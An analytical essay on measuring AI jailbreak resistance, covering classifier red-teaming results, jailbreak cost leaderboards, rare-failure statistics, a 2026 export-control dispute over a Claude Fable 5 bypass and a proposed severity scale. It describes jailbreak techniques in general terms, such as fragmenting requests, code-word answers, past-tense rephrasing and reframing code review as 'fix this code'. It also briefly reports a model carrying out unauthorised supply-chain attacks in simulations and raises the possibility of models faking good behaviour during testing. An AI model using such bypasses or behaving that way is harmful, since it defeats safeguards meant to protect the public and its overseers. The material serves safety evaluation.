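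As an invented example, suppose 20 people a year try to make a weapon. With an unguarded assistant, each needs 300 answers at ten a day, which takes 30 days. Half are willing to work that long, and each who does has a 10% chance of success, so on average one attack a year succeeds. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5% of attackers would keep going for 90, the expected number falls to 0.1. Without any assistant, attackers might need 150 days, and perhaps 1% would persist, for 0.02 successful attacks a year. The guarded assistant therefore adds 0.08 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.98 for the unguarded one.

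These results depend heavily on how long would-be killers are prepared to work. If 15% of them, rather than 5%, would persist for 90 days, the added risk rises 3.5-fold, to 0.28 attacks a year. The developer would have to rely on experts' judgement for that percentage, since nobody can survey would-be killers. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

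The estimate also goes out of date once the public starts looking for jailbreaks, so the developer keeps the red team working after release and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. This serves the same purpose as the alarm on the safe. In one simulation with example numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. A month would be much too slow for an attack that needs only a few days or a handful of answers, and they leave that problem open.

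### What attackers have had to spend

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters built around a written list of the kinds of content to block, against paid attackers. Zou and Hausenloy (2025) report in *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. People then spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions, though the prototype also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version with eight levels. After five days, four participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

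Attackers had got past the early filters by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words that a filter checking only the answer could not interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, a classifier that checks each answer together with the question. Splitting the work into two stages later reduced the compute it needed. In the final version, a check on the model's internal activations, which uses very little compute, covers every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier.

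Paid red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Safeguards | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
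| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, the first using the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system looks the strongest, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would still be about 12%. The comparison with the two systems in between shows almost nothing, since at their rate one would expect fewer than two. (This treats queries as independent, which they aren't, because attackers learn as they go.)

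The successful attack on the last system took 30 hours to find, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. An attacker who doesn't know in advance whether they will succeed as quickly should plan for something closer to the total, because the 30 hours leaves out the unsuccessful attempts. The total is still a very rough guide, since it is based on one success.

No red-teamer in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. But experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the earlier one. A paid programme can therefore miss attacks that a more determined group would find.

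Outside testers have had more success. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It also compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the older one in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed over seven hours and a new attack to break the newer one. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the comparison covers only one pair of systems.

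The institute's other results show that progress was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, reports that developing a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies had put most of their work into preventing biological misuse. All these times are for experts, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

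### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four companies' models with the same attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, encodings and appeals to authority, mostly adapted from papers and public forums. These can be combined in over a hundred million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

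They tested each combination on a few harmful requests and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tested the rest on a larger set, and finally on 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
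|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

As with Redwood's injury classifiers, systems can differ in how much effort an attack takes even if all of them would fail the worst-case standard. Here the effort differed by a factor of more than a hundred between products on sale in the same month.

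The $14,000 is an estimated lower bound, because none of the 1,000 random combinations tested against Fable 5 worked. If three in every thousand combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 random ones all failing would be about 5%, so the team could be 95% confident that the true share was lower. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to test more than 333 combinations on average, which the team priced at $14,200. Testing 2,000 combinations without success would have roughly doubled this estimate for the same model. The $14,200 figure also applies to Grok's and Gemini's defences against biological requests, where random search found nothing either.

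Even the low prices depend on how they are calculated. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks at $24, which is the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, screens each combination on eight requests and then checks the promising ones on about a hundred, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The models rank in the same order under each method. All three figures cover only the queries, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and never loses an account.

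Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the target responds, which can be much stronger. The results for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, show how much this matters. FAR.AI's combinations produced no universal jailbreak against it in any area, but experts at the UK institute found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but a clean result on the leaderboard doesn't rule out a jailbreak. FAR.AI itself describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its summary.

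Attackers can also choose among models. If Grok 4.5 is as useful for some attack as Fable 5, an attacker needs only enough resources to misuse Grok, and Anthropic's classifiers protect nobody from that attack. This is awkward for safety cases. Clymer and colleagues measure an assistant's risk against a world in which the developer doesn't release it. If there are already many cheap, badly guarded rivals, the baseline risk is high, so the same assistant appears to add less risk, and a developer could pass the test partly because its competitors are careless.

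Better safeguards on the leading models may still give governments and companies time to prepare. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so UK AISI doubts that anyone can keep every model with a dangerous ability well guarded. But if the first few models are hard to misuse, there is a gap, called an "adaptation buffer", before criminals can get the ability cheaply.

### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

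Cryptographers often have evidence about attacks that nobody has tried. For some ciphers, they have proved that anyone who broke the cipher could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem, such as factoring the product of two huge primes. These proofs are conditional, because nobody has proved that the problem itself is hard. AES has no such proof, and people trust it largely because experts have attacked it in public for decades. The difference between ciphers and AI assistants is therefore partly one of degree, but it is large. Nobody has shown that jailbreaking an assistant requires solving any hard problem, and assistants change every few months, so none of them gets decades of scrutiny.

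It is also much harder to know what an attacker is searching through. The designers of DES could count its keys, but nobody knows how many prompts would get past a given assistant's safeguards, or whether those prompts follow a pattern that would let an attacker skip most of the search. A small leak of information can be enough to allow that, as in the earlier example of the ten gibberish words. The resources testers needed for an attack are therefore only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, since the testers may have missed an easier attack. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have broken many that looked strong when their designers tested them.

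Automation lowers the cost of attacks further. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which had taken experts hours to break. For the assistant that fails on one attempt in 100,000, a program that chose its attempts well enough to succeed once in 1,000 would cut the expected cost from $27,000 to $270, even with the account closures. Defenders can automate too. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could run millions of combinations like theirs to collect training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

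The most serious problem is that the attacker may one day be an AI system far more capable than any red-teamer. A cipher's security is measured in computing steps, and if finding the key really does take that many steps, the attacker's skill makes no difference. The difficulty of a jailbreak is measured in hours of human work or dollars spent on today's tools, so the estimate holds only for attackers about as good as the ones in the test. A much better attacker could do in an hour what takes an expert a thousand. A figure of 1,736 hours is therefore little comfort to someone worried mainly about a superintelligent system probing its own overseers or other AI systems. It is quite reassuring for the case Clymer and colleagues set out to cover, a lone novice with $30,000, provided nobody gives the novice better tools.

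### Deciding what counts as a success

Each of these figures also depends on a judgement that an attack worked, and the three groups of testers define a universal jailbreak differently. Anthropic required a full universal jailbreak to get answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail. FAR.AI required one to work on three quarters of the requests in an area. UK AISI required one to extract forbidden information about as accurately as an unguarded model would supply it. FAR.AI used an automated grader to decide whether attacks worked. Compared with people's labels on 600 answers, the grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. Neither the grader nor the labellers checked whether the harmful instructions would work.

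Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that researchers hold back the whole field by trying to measure at the same time whether a model has the right rules and whether it keeps to them under attack. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. But some models will do that when a user simply asks, because their developers never trained them not to. Their low scores then reflect the developers' choice of rules and don't measure resistance to attack.

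They also point out that testers have lost a useful check. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier, by swapping the picture for a different one. So if a supposedly unlimited attack fails, the researchers know that something is wrong with the attack. With language models, automated attacks often failed even when nothing restricted them, while people typing by hand got through, so this check no longer worked. (The institute's automated technique came a year later, so the gap between people and programs may have narrowed.)

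Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler targets for attacks. A company could train a model to guard a secret key and reveal it only in response to a hidden phrase, much like a cipher. Researchers would know that a successful input exists and could tell for certain whether an attack had worked, so they could cleanly measure how good the attacks are.

Testing whether a model can guard a secret key would tell us less about how hard it is to get the model's help with a weapon, as proponents of the test acknowledge. People found by hand that putting a request in the past tense got past most leading models' safeguards, a weakness that automated attacks on simple test problems had not revealed. A model that guards its key perfectly might still explain how people used to make nerve gas. Simple targets seem most useful for checking the attackers' tools, but someone still has to use those tools on realistic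 harmful requests.

### Whether a high price shows alignment

A bank vault keeps thieves out regardless of what the bank has put in it. Similarly, if attackers need a lot of resources to get something out of an AI system, this shows that the system is hard to exploit, but not that it is trying to do what people want.

Anthropic's research suggests that much of the difficulty of jailbreaking its systems comes from the classifiers around the model. One comparison of old and new classifiers used a different Claude model with each, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't think this affected the result much, because earlier work had found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. If that is right, Anthropic could put the same classifiers around a model with much worse tendencies, and recipes for nerve agents would probably still take a lot of effort to extract. UK AISI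 found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack ($R^2$ = 0.097). Its researchers credit the improvements to the work that companies put into safeguards. This counts against the hope that models will become harder to jailbreak just by understanding better what people want.

A low price for a successful attack is just as ambiguous, because a well-meaning but gullible assistant might give a dangerous recipe to an attacker who spent only a few dollars deceiving it. To find out how much of the price comes from the model, testers could measure it once for the finished product and once with the classifiers switched off. The price without classifiers would be more relevant to alignment, though it would still depend on both the model's intentions and its gullibility.

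Better classifiers make the finished product behave more as its developer intends, so there is a case for counting them toward its alignment. But they do this only for harms that the developer thought to list. The classifiers in Anthropic's tests screen for content about weapons and would not detect an assistant quietly sabotaging a user's code.

The resources needed to jailbreak a system also don't measure how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on), and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. No outside attacker was involved, so the difficulty of jailbreaking the model has no bearing on this behaviour.

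The strength of the safeguards also depends partly on the model itself. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies partly on the claim that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. They argue that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and that the models of early 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through testing. Both arguments are about the model's aims and abilities, and counting red-team hours can't establish either. If a model behaved well only during testing, the measured effort needed to get past the safeguards would be wrong from the day of release.

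When a developer publishes a model's weights, little security remains to measure. Anyone can run the model without the classifiers, and a small amount of further training removes its refusals. Zou and Hausenloy report that researchers removed the refusals of Meta's Llama 2 this way for $200 while keeping its general abilities. This is a good reason to be careful about which weights to publish, but it is poor evidence about Llama 2's alignment, because the researchers trained it into a different model instead of finding an input on which the original failed.

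## Degrees of alignment and of severity

If every general system fails on some input, one reply is to treat alignment as a matter of degree. The commenter who said jailbreaks show that alignment is "imperfect" took this view. But failures differ in several respects, and a system can improve in one while getting worse in another.

### Four things to grade

You could grade a system by how often it fails, how much harm its failures do, how much provocation they take, or how long they last once they start. Two invented assistants show how these can conflict:

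| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it fails | Once in 10,000 conversations | Once in 100 million |
| Typical failure | Bad advice that costs the user $10 | Working instructions for a cyberattack |
| Provocation needed | None | Ten hours of work by an expert |
| How long it lasts | One reply | The rest of the conversation |

A does worse on frequency and provocation, and B does worse on harm and duration. An obvious way to combine frequency and harm is to multiply them, which gives A an average cost to its users of a tenth of a cent per conversation. If B's typical failure does $100,000 of damage, B's average cost is the same. At $1 million B is ten times as harmful as A, and at $10,000 it is a tenth as harmful. Ranking the two therefore requires an estimate of the damage the instructions lead to, which has to account for the possibility that most people who obtained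 them would never use them.

Even with an agreed figure, average harm is only one possible weighting. It treats 100,000 losses of $10 as equal to a single loss of $1 million, although a small firm might survive the first kind of loss and not the second. Average harm also tells us little about what a system is trying to do. A gives bad advice to people who asked for good advice, and B fails only under expert pressure, so someone could reasonably call B both better aligned and more dangerous. (If A gives bad advice only because it doesn't know any better, its failures are weak evidence about its aims too.)

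If one assistant is at least as good as another in all four respects and better in at least one, it ranks higher whatever weights the four are given. But most published measures cover only one or two of the four. FAR.AI's cost figures, for example, mostly measure provocation.

Customers often want a single number anyway. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five tests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on refusals, so the index also counts how often a model answers harmless requests of the same type, though it gives refusals more weight.

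The weight given to each measure can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a second refuses 85% and answers 95%. In a simple average, the second model leads by 90 to 82.5. If refusals count for three quarters of the score, the first leads by 88.75 to 87.5.

Artificial Analysis can defend favouring refusals because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is how attackers would encounter the models, but it means the index compares finished products with bare models.

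### Failures too rare to find by testing

Frequency looks like the easiest of the four to measure, but the failures that matter most may never occur in a test. Suppose an assistant fails once in a billion conversations and holds a billion conversations a day. The chance of at least one failure that day is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^9} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

If a system handles a billion conversations a day and fails in one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a week is 99.9%. To keep the chance of a failure in a year below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the rate to about one in 36 trillion. Showing by sampling, with 95% confidence, that the rate is even as low as one in a billion would take about three billion test conversations without a failure, and a person or a program would have to check every one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*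 (2026) describes alignment training as pushing bad answers into the tails of the distribution. Developers can rarely observe them there, but the public will still encounter them.

Because a model picks its words at random, it may give a harmful answer to a request only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

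The models' ranking also changed. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few answers per request, but less safe after about 1,000. A buyer comparing the two would therefore need to know how often people will make each request.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the team also used *importance sampling*. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it less safe and collected answers from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in a million tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 100 tries, the unsafe version gives it about ten times. Each occurrence counts as 1/100,000, so the average over the 100 tries is one in a million, which matches the original model's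 rate. In the team's tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. A model called Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of responding harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The team then had another model paraphrase the request 25 times, with no attempt at an attack, and the worst version had a 19% chance. A failure rate measured on one phrasing may therefore be a very poor predictor of the rate on another. The models tested were small and don't reason before answering, and the answers were classified as harmful or not by a fallible automated judge.

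### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that got a refusal in testing may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

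$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This can be close to 1 even if every $p_i$ is tiny, but often a few unusually effective queries account for most of the risk. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, the team assumed that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}.$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten most effective queries in the test, and used the formula to predict what would happen with many more queries.

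Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and according to the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who had tried 1,000 queries and seen no failures could predict that someone trying 100,000 would find one that elicits a failure about once in 60 tries.

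The team tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts for the most effective query, 34% were underestimates, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than judging whole answers.

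The forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale, far less than the step from a test to a billion conversations a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that people will ask the same kinds of things after release as in the test, though they acknowledge that attackers may instead adapt to the model. Their method is therefore better suited to the average-case standard than to the bounded-attacker one.

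Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rarer events, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used tiny models and a very simple behaviour, in which a random input makes a particular token the model's most probable next token. They found the true probabilities by running each model on over four billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The most accurate methods used importance sampling, this time by searching for inputs that produced the token.

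Wu and Hilton would still like a method that doesn't require finding such an input. They compare the problem to a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed-length string. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen string, but anyone can easily estimate how often random texts would produce it by treating the output as random. Similarly, testers might never find the ten words of gibberish that break an assistant, but they might be able to calculate from its internal workings that such words probably exist.

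They tried this by splitting the model's final internal state into two parts and treating the parts as independent. They paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real states into over four billion artificial ones, and counted how many of those would produce the token. This worked better than plain sampling but not as well as searching. They suggest that a better version could help detect a model that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test.

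*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, might consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last. The paper also proposes a formula for judging such estimates, in which the user sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. So even measuring frequency can involve choosing weights.

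### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had to decide how much one jailbreak mattered without an agreed way to measure this. The case concerned safeguards against misuse, not the model's own aims. Many press reports on the dispute between them rely on unnamed sources from one side or the other.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites sources who say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

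Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday night about a jailbreak its own researchers had found. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls that followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

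The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Friday evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to him, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks considers a bypass serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, and he said Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as one.

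A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and that the company had never refused to fix anything. The government may have had another reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

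When Anthropic warned that the same standard would halt all new releases, it assumed a rule against any jailbreak, but the government's case doesn't depend on such a rule. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too risky to release to the public without safeguards. If people could easily get past the safeguards on Fable 5, its release posed much the same risk. Nolan adds that an official told Axios the government was not worried about other models on the market, because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability.

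That makes Anthropic's prediction too broad, since officials were applying the standard only to the most capable models. But the company had a point about those models, because if any bypass is enough for a recall and every safeguard has some bypass, nobody can sell them.

### Whether Fable 5 had failed

People who read Amazon's report disagreed about whether it described a failure. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, received a copy from Anthropic and said Anthropic was not paying her. In her account, quoted by Willison, the researchers gave Fable 5 code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they told it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

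Moussouris considered this normal defensive work. People who fix software need to find the flaw, repair it and check that the repair holds. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

However, many jailbreaks consist of rewording a request that the model has just refused, and in one case Fable 5 did write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fox Business reports a much more serious finding than the one Moussouris describes. According to administration officials, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If Anthropic and the officials were describing the same technique, they can't both be right about what it gave an attacker.

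Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a dangerous one will slip through. It calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin", and says that Amazon's technique only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. If so, a safeguard failed to block a request it was set to block, but the model's answer was still acceptable. The worst-case standard is about whether the behaviour is acceptable, so the prompt would not have been a failing input.

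Officials were not satisfied with arguments of this kind. *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, repeats media reports from June 18 that the National Security Agency had concluded people could bypass Fable 5's guardrails. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and stop arguing that they had exaggerated it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had added its new classifier. Requests that the classifier blocks go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the change probably did little to limit what an attacker could learn from this technique.

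The extra false alarms could far outnumber the blocked attacks. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of those requests along with 1% of the harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would block 990 from attackers and about 100,000 from other users.

By June 30, the government had accepted a safeguard that let some attempts through, on a model whose developer openly expected people to find more jailbreaks. Officials were therefore not insisting on perfect resistance by then, whatever standard they had in mind on June 12.

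### A scale for jailbreaks

Once Fable 5 was back on sale, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score each jailbreak in four respects:

- **Capability gain**: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth**: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
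- **Ease of weaponization**: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Assessors can use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but not to lower it.

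The scale grades jailbreaks rather than AI systems, so it can't be used to compare an assistant that has one critical jailbreak with one that has fifty minor ones. It also doesn't cover what a model does when no one is trying to jailbreak it.

The CJS scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it might have made it easier to resolve. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique offered nothing that other models didn't, so it would have scored zero for capability gain and CJS-0 overall. According to the officials, it unlocked Mythos's abilities, so it would have scored near the top for capability gain. Testers could have checked which account was true by trying to do the same things with other models.

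A jailbreak's level can fall without any change to the model, because the scale compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbreak to make a model find the flaw that month, and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been rated at a high level. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

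This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but not for judging alignment. Someone who gives a burglar the key to a neighbour's house is no more trustworthy if the burglar turns out to have a copy already. A moving baseline also rewards a developer for having careless rivals, as it does in safety cases.

Adding up the four scores can also produce odd results. Suppose each runs from 0 to 4. A trick that gives slight help with a great many attacks, takes no effort to use and is well known scores $1+4+4+4=13$. A technique that finds one new critical flaw in software used all over the world, but is laborious and secret, might score $4+0+1+0=5$. The draft lists a flaw like this as a reason for assessors to raise the level. That is sensible, but in the most important cases the level would then depend more on their judgement than on the formula.

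Software engineers have long used a similar scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. Basic CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer is used for. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced its CVSS-based rules for repairs with a method that uses more context.

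The jailbreak scale has a similar gap. A technique could have the same calculated level whether it works only on a customer-service chatbot or also on a model that can operate a company's servers by itself, though it is far more dangerous in the second case. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it covers. It would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. The newsletter's author helped found that project and so has an interest in its success, though Anthropic is also represented among the founders.

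### Thresholds, tails and who does the grading

A grade alone is not enough to decide what to do. On June 12, officials had to choose between leaving Fable 5 on the market and removing it. Even with a rating of CJS-2, they would have needed a rule about which levels justify a recall, and Anthropic itself noted that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

A threshold brings back a pass mark, so two almost equally good systems can fall on opposite sides of it. That is not a serious objection by itself, since we accept the same thing with blood alcohol limits for drivers. But a threshold can also bring back the worst-case standard. If a model must have no CJS-4 jailbreaks, a single undiscovered one violates the rule. Regulators can avoid this by stating how much effort must go into the search for jailbreaks, as in the bounded-attacker standard.

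Another objection is that a good average can hide rare catastrophic failures. Suppose one assistant costs its user a dollar in every conversation, while another usually costs nothing but does $1 million of damage once in a million conversations. Both cost a dollar per conversation on average. A test of 10,000 conversations would measure the first assistant's losses exactly, but it would have a 99% chance of finding no failures in the second, making it look perfect.

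Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could reveal the problem if the second assistant's queries ranged smoothly from harmless to dangerous. They might miss it if the damage depended on a rare cue, like the word "fishing" in the experiments with poisonous recipes, because queries without the cue might give no hint of the damage. An average is also a poor guide when a single failure would be irreversible. For those cases, developers would have to report the worst failures separately, without letting good results elsewhere offset them.

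Developers may also end up rating bypasses of their own models. Anthropic sells Fable 5, judged the bypass to be minor and then drafted the scale for rating such bypasses. The rule against lowering a level offers little protection if the company also assigns the initial score, because a zero for capability gain ends the process. Yet the government was relying on companies to do much of this work. 张 reports that both the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency said they lacked the staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model on the market. Officials therefore wanted Anthropic to find and report jailbreaks in its own leading models.

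Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and has opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. Outsiders can have commercial interests too. Artificial Analysis chose the harms for its index partly on the advice of industry partners, and launched the index alongside a list of risks it had developed with Nvidia and Microsoft.

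Independent experts could check a company's scores if they had the details of each jailbreak, as Moussouris did once Anthropic gave her the report. Publishing those details would let anyone check the scores, but it would also make the jailbreaks more severe, because the score counts how easy a jailbreak is to discover.
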